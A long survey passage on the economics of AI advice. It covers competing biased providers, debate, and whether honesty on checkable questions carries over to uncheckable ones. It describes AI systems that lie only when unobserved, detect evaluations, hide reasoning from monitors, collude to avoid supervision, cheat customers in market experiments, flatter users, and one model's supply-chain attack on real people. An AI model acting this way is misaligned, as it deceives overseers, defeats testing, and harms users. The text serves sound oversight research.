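Collina and colleagues replace opposite biases with a more general condition. Let u(a, ω) be the user's payoff from action a in state ω, and U₁ to U_k the payoffs of k AI providers. The condition is that there are weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

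|w₁U₁(a, ω) + … + w_kU_k(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The user's payoff must therefore be within ε of a weighted average of the providers' payoffs, apart from a constant. She doesn't need to know the weights.

Medical models that favour their makers' drugs can meet this condition if every relevant company takes part. A sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so the commercial preferences cancel out when averaged.

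Suppose each company gets 1 if the patient takes the right treatment and 2 more if she takes its own. The average of the two payoffs is then 1 for the right treatment plus a constant 1, so ε is 0. As cheap-talk advisers, these companies would be extremists, because the maker of A would gain 2 from a wrong sale of A and only 1 from a correct sale of B. But Collina and colleagues assume that each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will continue any conversation. The user knows the rules and responds as well as possible. The table shows why silence is then unstable.

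| What the companies commit to | Patient | Maker of A | Maker of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model reveals anything, and she takes A | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| The maker of B switches to an honest model | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If she took B by default, the maker of A would switch instead. Under cheap talk, the maker of B could not use this remedy, because its model would still recommend B when A was right.

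The general proof has three steps.

1. Any provider could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user could then ignore the others, so the outcome is the same whichever provider switches.
2. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each already gets at least what it would get after the switch.
3. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs is therefore also at least as high as after the switch. That average is within ε of the user's payoff in both situations, so she gets at least what an aligned adviser would give her, minus 2ε.

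Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems of this form, which differ in how the user behaves and what she could learn.

- In the first, she talks to all the models. The guarantee holds in every equilibrium if an aligned model could teach her exactly which action is best given everything that she and the models know.
- In the second, an aligned model need only teach her roughly how good each action is. In return, she must report her honest estimates in every round and choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated payoff). Her information and the models' must also overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.
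- In the third, she evaluates all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best. This version needs no assumption about what she could learn, because a provider that switches to the aligned rule wins her custom.

The second guarantee is very weak in practice. Even with ε at 0 and only two actions, the formula keeps the user's loss below half the payoff scale only after about 10¹⁹ rounds of conversation. The true loss may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that. The third theorem is closest to how people and companies buy AI services. It requires the user to measure how well each model serves her, which she can do for questions whose answers she eventually learns.

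Providers also have to take account of one another. Collina and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of defendants are guilty and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor's and defence lawyer's payoffs add up to the judge's. If each designs its evidence as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence makes half of the guilty defendants indistinguishable from the innocent ones. The judge then gets 5/3 on average, the same as without advice, whereas she would get 2 if she knew who was guilty. A prosecutor who knew the defence's plan would gain by revealing who was guilty.

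The condition also fails easily when no adviser favours one of the options. If the patient could also choose to take no drug, the average of the two companies' payoffs would still be 1 higher for either drug than for no drug. The best choice of c halves this error, so ε is 0.5 and she could lose up to 1 under the guarantee, which is the most the advice could be worth.

### Tests of the condition

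To test the condition, Collina and colleagues measured whether a weighted combination of language models' judgements matches a target better than any single model's judgements do. The first target was gpt-4.1-mini's judgements of 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, when told to judge as an everyday person would. Each simulated adviser was the same model given one of 100 reworded versions of that instruction. The second target was people's average ratings of films in the MovieLens dataset, and each adviser was a model given one of 100 versions of an instruction to rate films as an average viewer.

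| Dataset | Reduction in mean squared error compared with the best single adviser | Advisers with a non-zero weight |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | about 52% | about 18 of 100 |
| MovieLens | about 75% | about 26 of 100 |

Because the errors are squared, the typical error fell by about 31 percent in the first test and by half in the second. A simple average did much worse than the fitted weights, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single adviser. The theorems hold as long as good weights exist, but a user who averaged several models' answers would not get these reductions in error.

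The third test used OpinionQA, which contains the answers that individual people and nine language models gave to American opinion surveys. Collina and colleagues randomly selected 50 people from each survey. A weighted combination of the models matched a person's answers better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as they added models.

These results make the condition more plausible, but they don't show that actual providers meet it. The theorems limit the largest error over all actions and states, whereas the tests measure average errors. Rewording an instruction to one model produces much milder differences than rival companies' commercial interests would. None of the models in these tests was trying to influence anyone, so the results don't show whether competition would make an adviser more honest.

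Collina and colleagues also simulated the competition, with up to six advisers whose payoffs they set out in tables. The user always got at least what the theorem guaranteed, and in most cases adding a second adviser improved her result considerably. The simulations test the mathematics, not how AI companies behave, because the simulated advisers calculated their best rules from known payoffs.

### One model for every user

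A company usually serves many people who want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to this case in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. They assume that each provider's payoff is a sum of parts, one for each user, and that each user's payoff is close to a weighted combination of the providers' parts for her. If providers can commit to a different rule for each user, every user does nearly as well as she would with an aligned adviser that had only the information the providers share.

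This guarantee can fail if each provider must offer the same model to everyone, as it does when it publishes the weights. Suppose there are two providers and two users. The first provider gets 1/3 if user 1 makes the right choice and 2/3 if user 2 does nothing, and the second provider's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. If neither provider reveals anything, both users do nothing and each provider gets 2/3. If either provider reveals the truth, both users choose correctly and each provider gets only 1/3, so silence is an equilibrium. With personalised models, the first provider would inform user 1 and the second would inform user 2.

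A stronger condition restores the guarantee for shared models when providers can reveal everything they know. Each provider's payoff must be close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, and each user must get a positive weight from at least one provider. A user can then lose up to 2ε divided by the largest weight any provider gives her, so users who get little weight from every provider have little protection. Adding one user with unusual interests can also remove the guarantee for existing users of a shared model, but not for users of personalised models.

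On OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users, Collina and colleagues found that errors were about 30 to 40 percent larger under the stronger condition than under the weaker one. When they divided people by political ideology, the weight on the most neglected group ranged from less than 1/10,000 for the worst single model to about 1/7 for the best. Adding one or two more models improved the worst case by orders of magnitude.

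This argument for personalisation conflicts with a worry from Egorov and Sonin's 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, in which an AI tilts its answers towards each user's politics. The two differ in what the user rewards. In Collina and colleagues' model, she chooses the provider whose advice leads to the best decisions. If she instead chose the one that made her feel best off, competition could reward flattery.

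### An expert, a quack and a judge

The advisers discussed so far care about what the listener does. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies two speakers who care only about which of them the listener picks. One is an expert who knows the state, a number drawn evenly from −1 to 1, and the other is a quack who knows nothing about it. The listener, called the judge, wants to pick the expert. Her only help is a weak signal of her own, which is off by at most r.

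In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert reports the truth and the quack guesses a number at random from the whole scale. If only one report is within r of her signal, she knows it comes from the expert. If both reports are, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert, so she can pick either. Overall, she picks the expert with probability 1 − r/2 + r²/6.

| Largest error in the judge's signal (r) | How often she picks the expert | How often she learns the state for certain |
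|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 58% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |

With r at 0.5, a guess of 0 fits her signal 50 percent of the time, and a guess of 1 only 25 percent. If she tossed a coin whenever both reports fitted, the quack would guess near the middle of the scale. She therefore has to favour the more extreme report when both fit. On average, a guess of 0 that fits her signal should win about 42 percent of the time, and a guess of 1 that fits should win about 83 percent. Every guess then gives the quack the same 21 percent chance of being picked.

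The expert has no incentive to exaggerate to get this bonus for extreme reports. Hörner and Onuchic prove that replacing the truth with another report gains the expert at most what the same switch would gain the quack on average, which is nothing. A false report also risks contradicting the judge's signal, which the truth never does. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's models of a single expert, the reward is the listener's opinion, and the expert panders. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the reward depends on the judge's choice, so she can treat two equally credible speakers differently.

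Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to chatbot training, in which people compare two answers and developers reward the kind that people prefer. The expert is a system that has the data or search tool needed for a question, and the quack is one that lacks it and makes up an answer. Comparison alone can keep the informed system truthful, provided raters who find two answers equally credible lean towards the one they expected less. Raters who split such cases evenly encourage made-up answers that sound safe.

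The basic version of the model also predicts that made-up answers have the same distribution as true ones. They move towards the middle if extreme truths are rare, or if the system that makes them up has the better reputation. If the judge thinks a speaker is 60 percent likely to be the expert and r is 0.5, that speaker guesses only between −2/3 and 2/3 when it is the quack. Developers could test whether a well-regarded system's errors are less extreme than an unknown system's.

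The model has important limits as a guide to training. Raters must lean the right way by the right amount, although they gain nothing from doing so. If people prefer answers that confirm what they believe, as Shapira and colleagues suppose in their account of sycophancy, they lean the wrong way. One of the two speakers must also be better informed than the other, and the proof doesn't apply if each knows something the other doesn't. Finally, the judge needs some information of her own. A rater asked whether life without awareness is good for a patient may have no signal that rules out either answer, and she would then do no better than chance.

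AI debate is related to these models. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. As Collina and colleagues describe it, two AIs take turns arguing about a claim and a person picks the winner, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later studied which questions an honest debater can win when the judge makes only a limited number of decisions. The judge must be able to check some step of the argument. Otherwise, debaters assigned to treatments A and B are like the two extremists, and which of them wins does not depend on which treatment is right. A more elaborate debate does not always help. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of organising the exchange gives their judge a better chance of finding the expert. If the judge's signal is fairly precise, with r below 1/4, letting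 the second speaker hear the first makes her worse off in every equilibrium with a truthful expert.

### Shared bias and collusion

The main objection to relying on competition is that AI advisers may not be independent. Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models may share biases and mistakes. They might also coordinate. These problems would violate a different assumption in each result.

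| Source of the listener's gain | What a shared bias or mistake removes | What collusion removes |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite biases on one question | The second adviser's reason to object | The second adviser's willingness to object |
| Different biases on two questions | The difference in direction, or the accuracy of the answers | Each adviser's independent choice of its answer |
| Biases that average out | A weighted average that matches the user's payoff | Each provider's freedom to switch alone |
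| An expert against a quack | The certainty that one speaker knows the truth | The contest to be picked |

More advisers do not help if they all have the same bias. Suppose the patient is 30 percent confident that treatment A is right and otherwise expects it to be B. Two companies each get 1 if she takes the right treatment and another 2 if she takes A. One commits to a model that recommends A whenever A is right and in 3/7 of the cases where B is right. The other company's model reveals nothing. She is right 70 percent of the time, as she would be without advice. Each company gets 1.9 on average, compared with 1.6 if either were honest, so neither wants to switch.

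The argument that many imperfect models will average out has the same weakness. Collina and colleagues show that if each model's payoff is an independent random draw centred on the user's, enough models will almost certainly satisfy the condition. With ten actions and ten states, 415 models are enough for a 95 percent chance that ε is at most 0.1, but few markets have that many independent providers. If the models' errors are correlated, even an unlimited number may not be enough. For example, if each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of a simple average's error stays above 0.14 however many models are averaged.

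When Collina and colleagues grouped Americans in OpinionQA by political ideology, the models' combined answers consistently matched very conservative people least well. This is weak evidence that the models lean the same way, though that group's opinions may just be harder to predict.

A shared mistake is a separate problem from a shared bias. Competition can expose information that an adviser hides, but it can't supply information that none of the advisers has. The theorems compare the user's result with the result of consulting an aligned adviser who has the same information as the models. If every model has learned the same false claim about treatment A, an aligned adviser would repeat it too.

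Collusion matters because an equilibrium rules out only departures by one provider at a time. In the example where each company has a stake of 2 in its own drug, even a cartel would not threaten the patient. If both companies stayed silent and she took A, the maker of A would gain 0.5 compared with honesty and the maker of B would lose 1.5, so no payment between them could leave both better off. But suppose the stakes are 6 for the maker of A and 2 for the maker of B. The biases still cancel, with weights of 1/4 and 3/4. If both stayed silent, the maker of A would now gain 2.5 and the maker of B would lose 1.5. The maker of A could then pay its rival 2 to stay silent. Both companies would be 0.5 better off, and the patient would take the right drug only half the time.

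AI systems might not need a payment to collude. If two advisers are copies of one model with a common goal, they act as a single player, and neither gains by exposing the other. Even models from different companies could share a goal that their makers did not intend, such as avoiding closer supervision, and they would then have the same bias on questions that affect that goal. Two products with different names therefore may not give a user an independent second opinion.

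## Whether honesty on questions we can check tells us about questions we cannot

Users who can't get an independent second opinion can still check an adviser's record. A family deciding whether to prolong the life of a relative who has no awareness will never learn whether the AI's answer was right, but they can learn how often the same AI told the truth about drug doses, court rulings and arithmetic. The argument for trusting the AI on the family's question because of this record has five steps.

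1. The AI has honestly answered many questions that people could check.
2. A misaligned AI would probably have lied on some of them.
3. The AI is therefore probably aligned.
4. An aligned AI is honest whether or not anyone can check.
5. Its answer to the family is therefore probably honest.

Sceptics reject the second step because a misaligned AI that lied only where nobody could catch it would have the same clean record as an honest one. The fourth step could fail even for an AI with no hidden aims, if training made it honest only about the kinds of questions its trainers could grade.

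### What sixty clean checks are worth

Suppose the family starts with even odds that the AI is aligned, so α is 0.5. An aligned AI never lies, and a misaligned one lies on 5 percent of questions, whether or not anyone checks them. (This leaves honest mistakes aside.) After n checks without a lie, Bayes' rule gives

P(aligned | n clean checks) = α / [α + (1 − α) × 0.95ⁿ]

If a misaligned AI would lie on 5 percent of questions, whether or not we can check them, it would pass 60 checks only 4.6 percent of the time. Sixty clean checks therefore raise the probability that the AI is aligned from 50 to about 96 percent. The probability that its next unchecked answer is honest is higher, at 0.956 + 0.044 × 0.95, or 99.8 percent, because even a misaligned AI would usually answer honestly.

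Suppose a misaligned AI can tell which questions people will check, and is honest only on those. It passes every check, just as an aligned AI does, so the probability of alignment stays at 50 percent whether people make 60 checks or 60,000. Unlike the enemy in Sobel's model, which earns trust and then exposes itself by lying, this AI is never exposed, because it lies only on questions nobody can check.

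The family probably doesn't know whether a misaligned AI could recognise the checks. The table shows how the value of a clean record depends on how likely they think this is.

| Probability that a misaligned AI recognises checks | P(aligned) after 60 clean checks | Highest P(aligned) that clean checks can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

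If they think the probability is 0.2, the first 60 checks provide nearly all the information they can get from checking. They would learn more from evidence about whether the AI can spot a check than from another thousand checks.

Users can avoid the problem when questions are expensive but possible to check. A hospital could let the AI answer 6,000 questions, then draw 60 at random and pay specialists to investigate them. Because the hospital draws the sample after the AI has answered, the AI's answers can't depend on which ones will be checked. Random checks don't help with the family's question, because no specialist could grade the answer.

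### Tests that look like real tasks

A developer may be able to hide tests among real tasks. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer who can simulate a task many times before deciding whether to use an AI for it. The developer cannot pay or punish the AI. An aligned AI does what the developer wants, while a misaligned one wants to do the opposite in real use and doesn't care what happens in a simulation. The task can be giving advice, if the AI alone knows which of two actions is right.

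If the misaligned AI knows when it is in a test, it passes every time and then does as it likes. Suppose instead that it cannot tell, and that the developer will use it only if it behaves well in all N tests. It gets R from behaving badly in real use, −1 from behaving well there, and 0 if the developer never uses it. Since every occasion looks the same and it remembers none of the others, all it can choose is a probability p of behaving well each time. Its expected payoff is

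pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p]

where pᴺ is its chance of passing every test and the bracket is what it expects from real use. If p were 1, it would always pass but then get −1. Its best choice is

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

This is always below 1, so enough tests will almost certainly catch it. The table shows a very patient case, in which R is 99 and the developer starts with even odds that the AI is aligned.

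| Number of tests | How often a misaligned AI behaves well | Chance that it passes every test | P(aligned) after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 67% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 34.9% | 74% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 20.3% | 83% |
| 300 | 98.7% | 1.8% | 98% |

Passing sixty tests now raises the probability that an AI is aligned to 83 percent instead of 96, because this kind of misaligned AI misbehaves less often when it faces more tests. But p, its chance of passing each test, never exceeds 0.99 however many tests there are, so additional tests keep catching more misaligned AIs.

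A developer who would accept some bad behaviour can do better than by using only aligned AIs. Suppose the developer gains 1 from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one, and R is 9. The developer sets a pass mark of just under 90 percent good behaviour over many tests and commits to using any AI that meets it. A misaligned AI then behaves well just often enough to pass, since it prefers that to not being used. The developer gets about 0.9 on average, compared with 0.5 from using only aligned AIs. This works only if the developer can commit, because an AI that expected to be used whatever its record would always misbehave. If a misaligned AI would rather behave well every time than go unused, the developer can get it to do so.

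These results depend on what the AI remembers. An AI that knew there would be exactly 300 tests, and could count them, would behave well 300 times and badly the next time. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest running many copies of the system or resetting it to the same state before each test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that effective tests require the agent to forget whether it has acted in a simulation before. A language model that starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones roughly meets this condition, but a model that keeps notes between conversations may not.

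If the AI does remember, the developer could draw the number of tests at random and keep it secret. Chen and colleagues prove that this also works if the developer can commit to the result of the draw, but that without commitment such tests are useless. At the last point where testing might end, a misaligned AI knows that the task is real and will certainly misbehave. The developer has learned nothing from its good behaviour until then, so a developer who wouldn't have used the AI untested won't use it now. When the AI forgets, the developer can catch misaligned AIs without committing to anything.

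The AI may also notice clues about whether a task is real. Chen and colleagues find that the tests still catch misaligned AIs if every clue also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. To gain from being used, a misaligned AI must misbehave after at least one clue, and with enough tests that clue will come up many times. The method can fail if a clue appears only in real use. More generally, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests may stop predicting how AI systems behave in real use unless evaluators account for systems that recognise tests and respond strategically.

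On questions the developer cannot check, a misaligned AI doesn't need to detect whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues require a task that the developer can both simulate and grade. The developer can put the family's question into a test but cannot grade the answer, so the AI can lie about it as safely in the test as in real use.

### How often AI systems suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its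 chain of thought.

A model that often suspects a test can't necessarily tell tests from real use. If Mythos 5.2 were suspicious in 96 percent of ordinary conversations, as it is in tests, its suspicion wouldn't help it distinguish the two. If it were suspicious in only 10 percent of ordinary conversations, it would be unsuspicious about 22 times as often in real use as in tests (0.90 to 0.04), and a misaligned model could choose to lie only when unsuspicious. But it would still lie in 4 percent of tests, so 60 gradable tests would have a 91 percent chance of catching it at least once. The 96 percent figure is therefore a serious warning about the tests, but it doesn't make them worthless.

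We also need to know how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during audits, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that it had in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. But cheema complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how those choices changed. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, its record overstates its honesty in real use.

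Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also go with worse behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, the earlier model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its true answers were therefore a poor guide to what it would do. This evidence concerns actions rather than advice, but it weakens any general inference from honest answers to good conduct.

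Evaluators could look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it treats checked and unchecked questions differently, but this is becoming less reliable as models learn to do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网 reports that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models in AISI's tests had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, says that some of the properties it examines are weakening faster than expected.

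### Honesty as a trained habit

The arithmetic so far assumes that a misaligned AI chooses each answer to serve some aim. A model may instead have a trained habit of reporting what it believes, whether or not anyone can check the answer. Training changes weights that the model uses on every question, so rewarding honesty about drug doses might also make it more honest about ethics. Anthropic wants something like this from Claude. Its published constitution for the model, which cheema quotes, asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

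Some experiments support the hope that honesty on questions we can check carries over to questions we cannot. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories in which AIs behave well, also helped. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' behaviour on that test but not on separate audits.

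Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over and Lindsey described what often happens. For someone relying on a model's record, the most important result is probably that direct practice failed to carry over, because a model can earn a clean record on questions like those it trained on while changing very little elsewhere. Neither source measured honesty on questions that nobody can grade.

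Suppose the family is certain that the AI has no hidden aims and knows the right answer. They think there is a 70 percent chance that its honesty extends to questions like theirs. If it doesn't, they expect the AI to agree with whoever is asking, which makes it right half the time. The chance of a true answer is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85 percent. That makes the advice well worth having, but checking more of the AI's answers about drug doses and finding them honest won't raise that figure.

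Developers could get better evidence by leaving some kinds of checkable question out of honesty training and then testing the model on them. If a model trained to be honest only about medicine and mathematics were also honest about history and law, it would be more plausible that its honesty extends to ethics. This test can show whether a habit of honesty carries over to new subjects, but it would not expose a strategic AI, which would answer historical questions honestly because people can check the answers.

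### Advice as a credence good

Economists have long studied credence goods, such as car repair, medicine and financial advice, where the buyer can't judge whether the seller is honest. They have found remedies that don't depend on trusting the seller's record.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used a standard market with four experts and four customers. Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. An expert can cheat by giving too little treatment, giving too much, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

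Two rules restrict this cheating. Liability requires the expert to solve the problem. Verifiability means the customer can see which treatment the expert gave, so the expert can charge only for that one. The table gives the theory's predictions for selfish experts who compete on price.

| Rule | Prices | What experts do | Customer's average gain | Expert's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Always give the cheap treatment | 2 | 1 |
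| Verifiability | 3 for the cheap treatment, 7 for the expensive one | Give the right treatment | 5 | 1 |
| Liability | 5 | Solve every problem but overcharge for small ones | 5 | 1 |

Verifiability works in theory because competition leads experts to set prices that earn them the same amount, 1, from either treatment, so they have no reason to give the wrong one. This resembles Bergemann and colleagues' proposal to cancel an AI's stake in treatment A by paying it to recommend B.

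Liability does not help the family, because nobody could prove the advice wrong. Equal profits can help as long as the family can see what the provider earns from each recommendation. They could reasonably prefer an AI whose maker earns the same whichever choice they make, although this would not remove a preference the AI itself acquired in training.

In the experiments, liability worked much better than verifiability. When language models played both roles in Erlei's markets, no customer and expert traded successfully without liability. The expert models set high prices and consistently intended to cheat, and the customer models stayed away. Markets between people did better than theory predicts for selfish experts, because some experts cared about their customers and customers were more trusting. Liability improved the markets between people, but verifiability did not.

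When no liability rule protected them, human customers were warier of AI experts than of human ones. The one exception was when the AI experts had data from earlier human markets and customers could see the treatment. These AI experts set sensible prices and attracted more customers, but often gave them too little treatment. AI experts generally earned more than human experts at the customers' expense, so companies have a reason to use AI experts.

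Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. Most did, usually choosing either their own profit or the largest total gain for everyone. When customers could see the goal, experts whose AIs pursued the total gain took business from the others, and these markets did better than markets with only people. The improvement disappeared when the goal was hidden. Customers could trust the displayed goal because the experiment enforced it, but a company's own statement about its model has no such guarantee.

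Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran similar markets with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, as every expert and customer. In single encounters without liability, the markets again mostly failed, except when experts were instructed to value the total gain and attracted customers with ruinously low prices. Over 16 rounds, falling prices brought most customers in, but experts without instructions to care about others kept cheating. Customers considered how low the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave experts. Letting customers recognise experts they had dealt with before had only small, inconsistent effects on honesty.

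Experts cheated both when prompted to be selfish and when given no goal. This is stronger evidence than the Confidence Game experiment provides, because the model in that experiment was prompted to maximise its payoff. GPT-5.1 also answered every comprehension question correctly, so it probably didn't cheat through misunderstanding. However, the instructions referred only to "Player A" and "Player B" and gave numerical payoffs, so a model might treat this as a game where cheating is part of play. Newer models may also behave differently. The experiments do show that a model can understand a situation and still take advantage of customers who know less.

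### Checking only the answers that surprise

Most users check some of an AI's answers, and may be more likely to check one that surprises them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that this habit can produce flattery. In their model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, but the AI may be less reliable on the user's topic. The company chooses in advance how a less reliable AI will turn its assessment into an answer. The company wants the user to believe that the answer came from an AI as reliable as advertised, and gains nothing directly when the AI agrees with her.

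Suppose a user expects a drug to help 20 percent of patients, and the evidence the AI has seen points to 30 percent. A model as reliable as advertised would give that evidence a weight of 0.8 and answer 28 percent. The actual model is less reliable, so it should give the evidence a weight of 0.5 and answer 25 percent. Honest answers from a less reliable model stay closer to what users already think, which reveals that it is less reliable, so the company makes the model exaggerate. With these weights, the company's best policy is for the model to answer about 26.3 percent instead of 25 if the user never checks, and about 25.5 percent even if she checks every answer.

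The distortion can reverse direction if she checks surprising answers more often. On average, a check lowers her confidence in the weaker model, even if it answers honestly, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. In this example, one check typically cuts the odds she gives to the advertised reliability by about a quarter. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers back towards 20. If surprising answers attract enough extra checks, some answers end up closer to her expectation than the model's own assessment is. Cheng and Reshidi call this sycophancy, and they prove that no pattern of checking makes honest reporting the company's best policy.

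A user who checks in this way also collects a misleading record, because she mostly checks answers that contradict her and rarely those that agree with her. Choosing at random which answers to check would remove this reason for flattery, though the theory still predicts some exaggeration.

In Cheng and Reshidi's model, flattery becomes almost universal as the AI's advertised reliability approaches perfection, wherever users are more likely to check a more surprising answer. It disappears as the AI's actual reliability on the topic falls towards zero or rises towards the advertised level, so flattery doesn't simply increase with the gap between the two. Cheng and Reshidi offer this as one reason why sycophancy varies by topic, and cite a finding that AI models adopt users' wrong answers more often in international law than in elementary mathematics.

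The theory fits less well where nobody can check any answers. Surprising answers are then no more likely to be checked than others, so the theory predicts that the company will make its model exaggerate. Yet Cheng and Reshidi also cite evidence that models flatter users more on matters of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. Flattery on the family's question would therefore need another cause, such as training on ratings from people who prefer agreement.

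## Whether AI advisers and their users behave as the theory assumes

Cheap talk theory assumes that an adviser chooses each message to bring about the action it wants, and that the listener knows this and discounts the message by the right amount. The first assumption fails if a model flatters out of habit, and the second if a user believes the flattery. Researchers have tested both assumptions, first with people in laboratories and more recently with language models and their users.

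### People reveal more than equilibrium allows

The standard laboratory result comes from *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang 2003, published in a journal in 2006). Pairs of people played a simple version of the dose game. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, with equal probability) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the number. The sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by d.

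In the most informative equilibrium, the correlation between the number and the action should be 1 when d is 0.5, 0.87 when d is 1.2, 0.71 when d is 2, and 0 when d is 4. People did communicate less as d rose, and their average earnings were close to the predicted ones. But senders revealed more, and receivers relied on the messages more, than they would in equilibrium.

The difference is clearest when d is 4, where theory allows only babbling, so messages should carry no information about the number. When the message was "5", the number averaged 3.25, while babbling predicts an average of 5. The number was 1 in 44 percent of these cases, 3 in 16 percent and 5 in 29 percent. A sender who sees 1 and wants an action of 5 will send "5" if it expects the receiver to believe it, and a truthful sender who sees 5 will send the same message. This probably explains why 1 and 5 were the most common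 numbers behind it.

Cai and Wang explain the pattern with levels of reasoning. At the lowest level, senders tell the truth and receivers believe them. At the next level, a sender names the action it wants, as if the receiver would believe it, and a receiver subtracts d from whatever the sender says. Higher levels repeat the process. About three quarters of the participants consistently matched one of these levels, and they showed no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds. Earnings were close to equilibrium because random pairing often put senders and receivers of different levels together, and the resulting gains and losses tended to cancel out.

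### Eight language models in the dose game

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the adviser's role to eight language models. Each prompt included the value of ω to six decimal places, the bias b and both players' payoffs, and asked for a single message. The experiment covered five biases from 0 to 0.12, with 200 states for each, and used three prompt wordings: one was neutral, one told the model to maximise its payoff, and one stressed accurate and honest communication.

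Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer without a long stage of reasoning, while the other four, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reason first. The study covers 39,569 calls, including later additions to the original design. The listener was a program fitted to messages with known true states, then used to estimate the state from each of the other messages.

To measure how much the messages revealed, the researchers divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated the share of uncertainty about the right bin that a message removed. A score of 1 means the messages reveal the bin, and 0 means they reveal nothing. The table leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4 percent of calls.

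| Bias b | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages | Adviser's expected loss in equilibrium | Models' typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

The models' messages became less informative as the bias b grew, as theory predicts, but at every positive bias they were far more informative than any equilibrium allows. The models gave the exact state ω when b was 0 and generally gave ω + b when b was positive. With b at 0.01, 99.5 percent of the numbers they gave were within 0.002 of ω + b. Their messages were almost equally informative whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoff.

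The models made precise but false statements, rather than the vague but true ones that equilibrium theory predicts. A patient who knows the bias can easily correct for it. Suppose the bias b is 0.12 and the best dose is 0.5. The model recommends 0.62, and the patient subtracts 0.12 and takes the right dose. She loses nothing, while the model loses b², or 0.0144, because the dose is 0.12 below the one it prefers.

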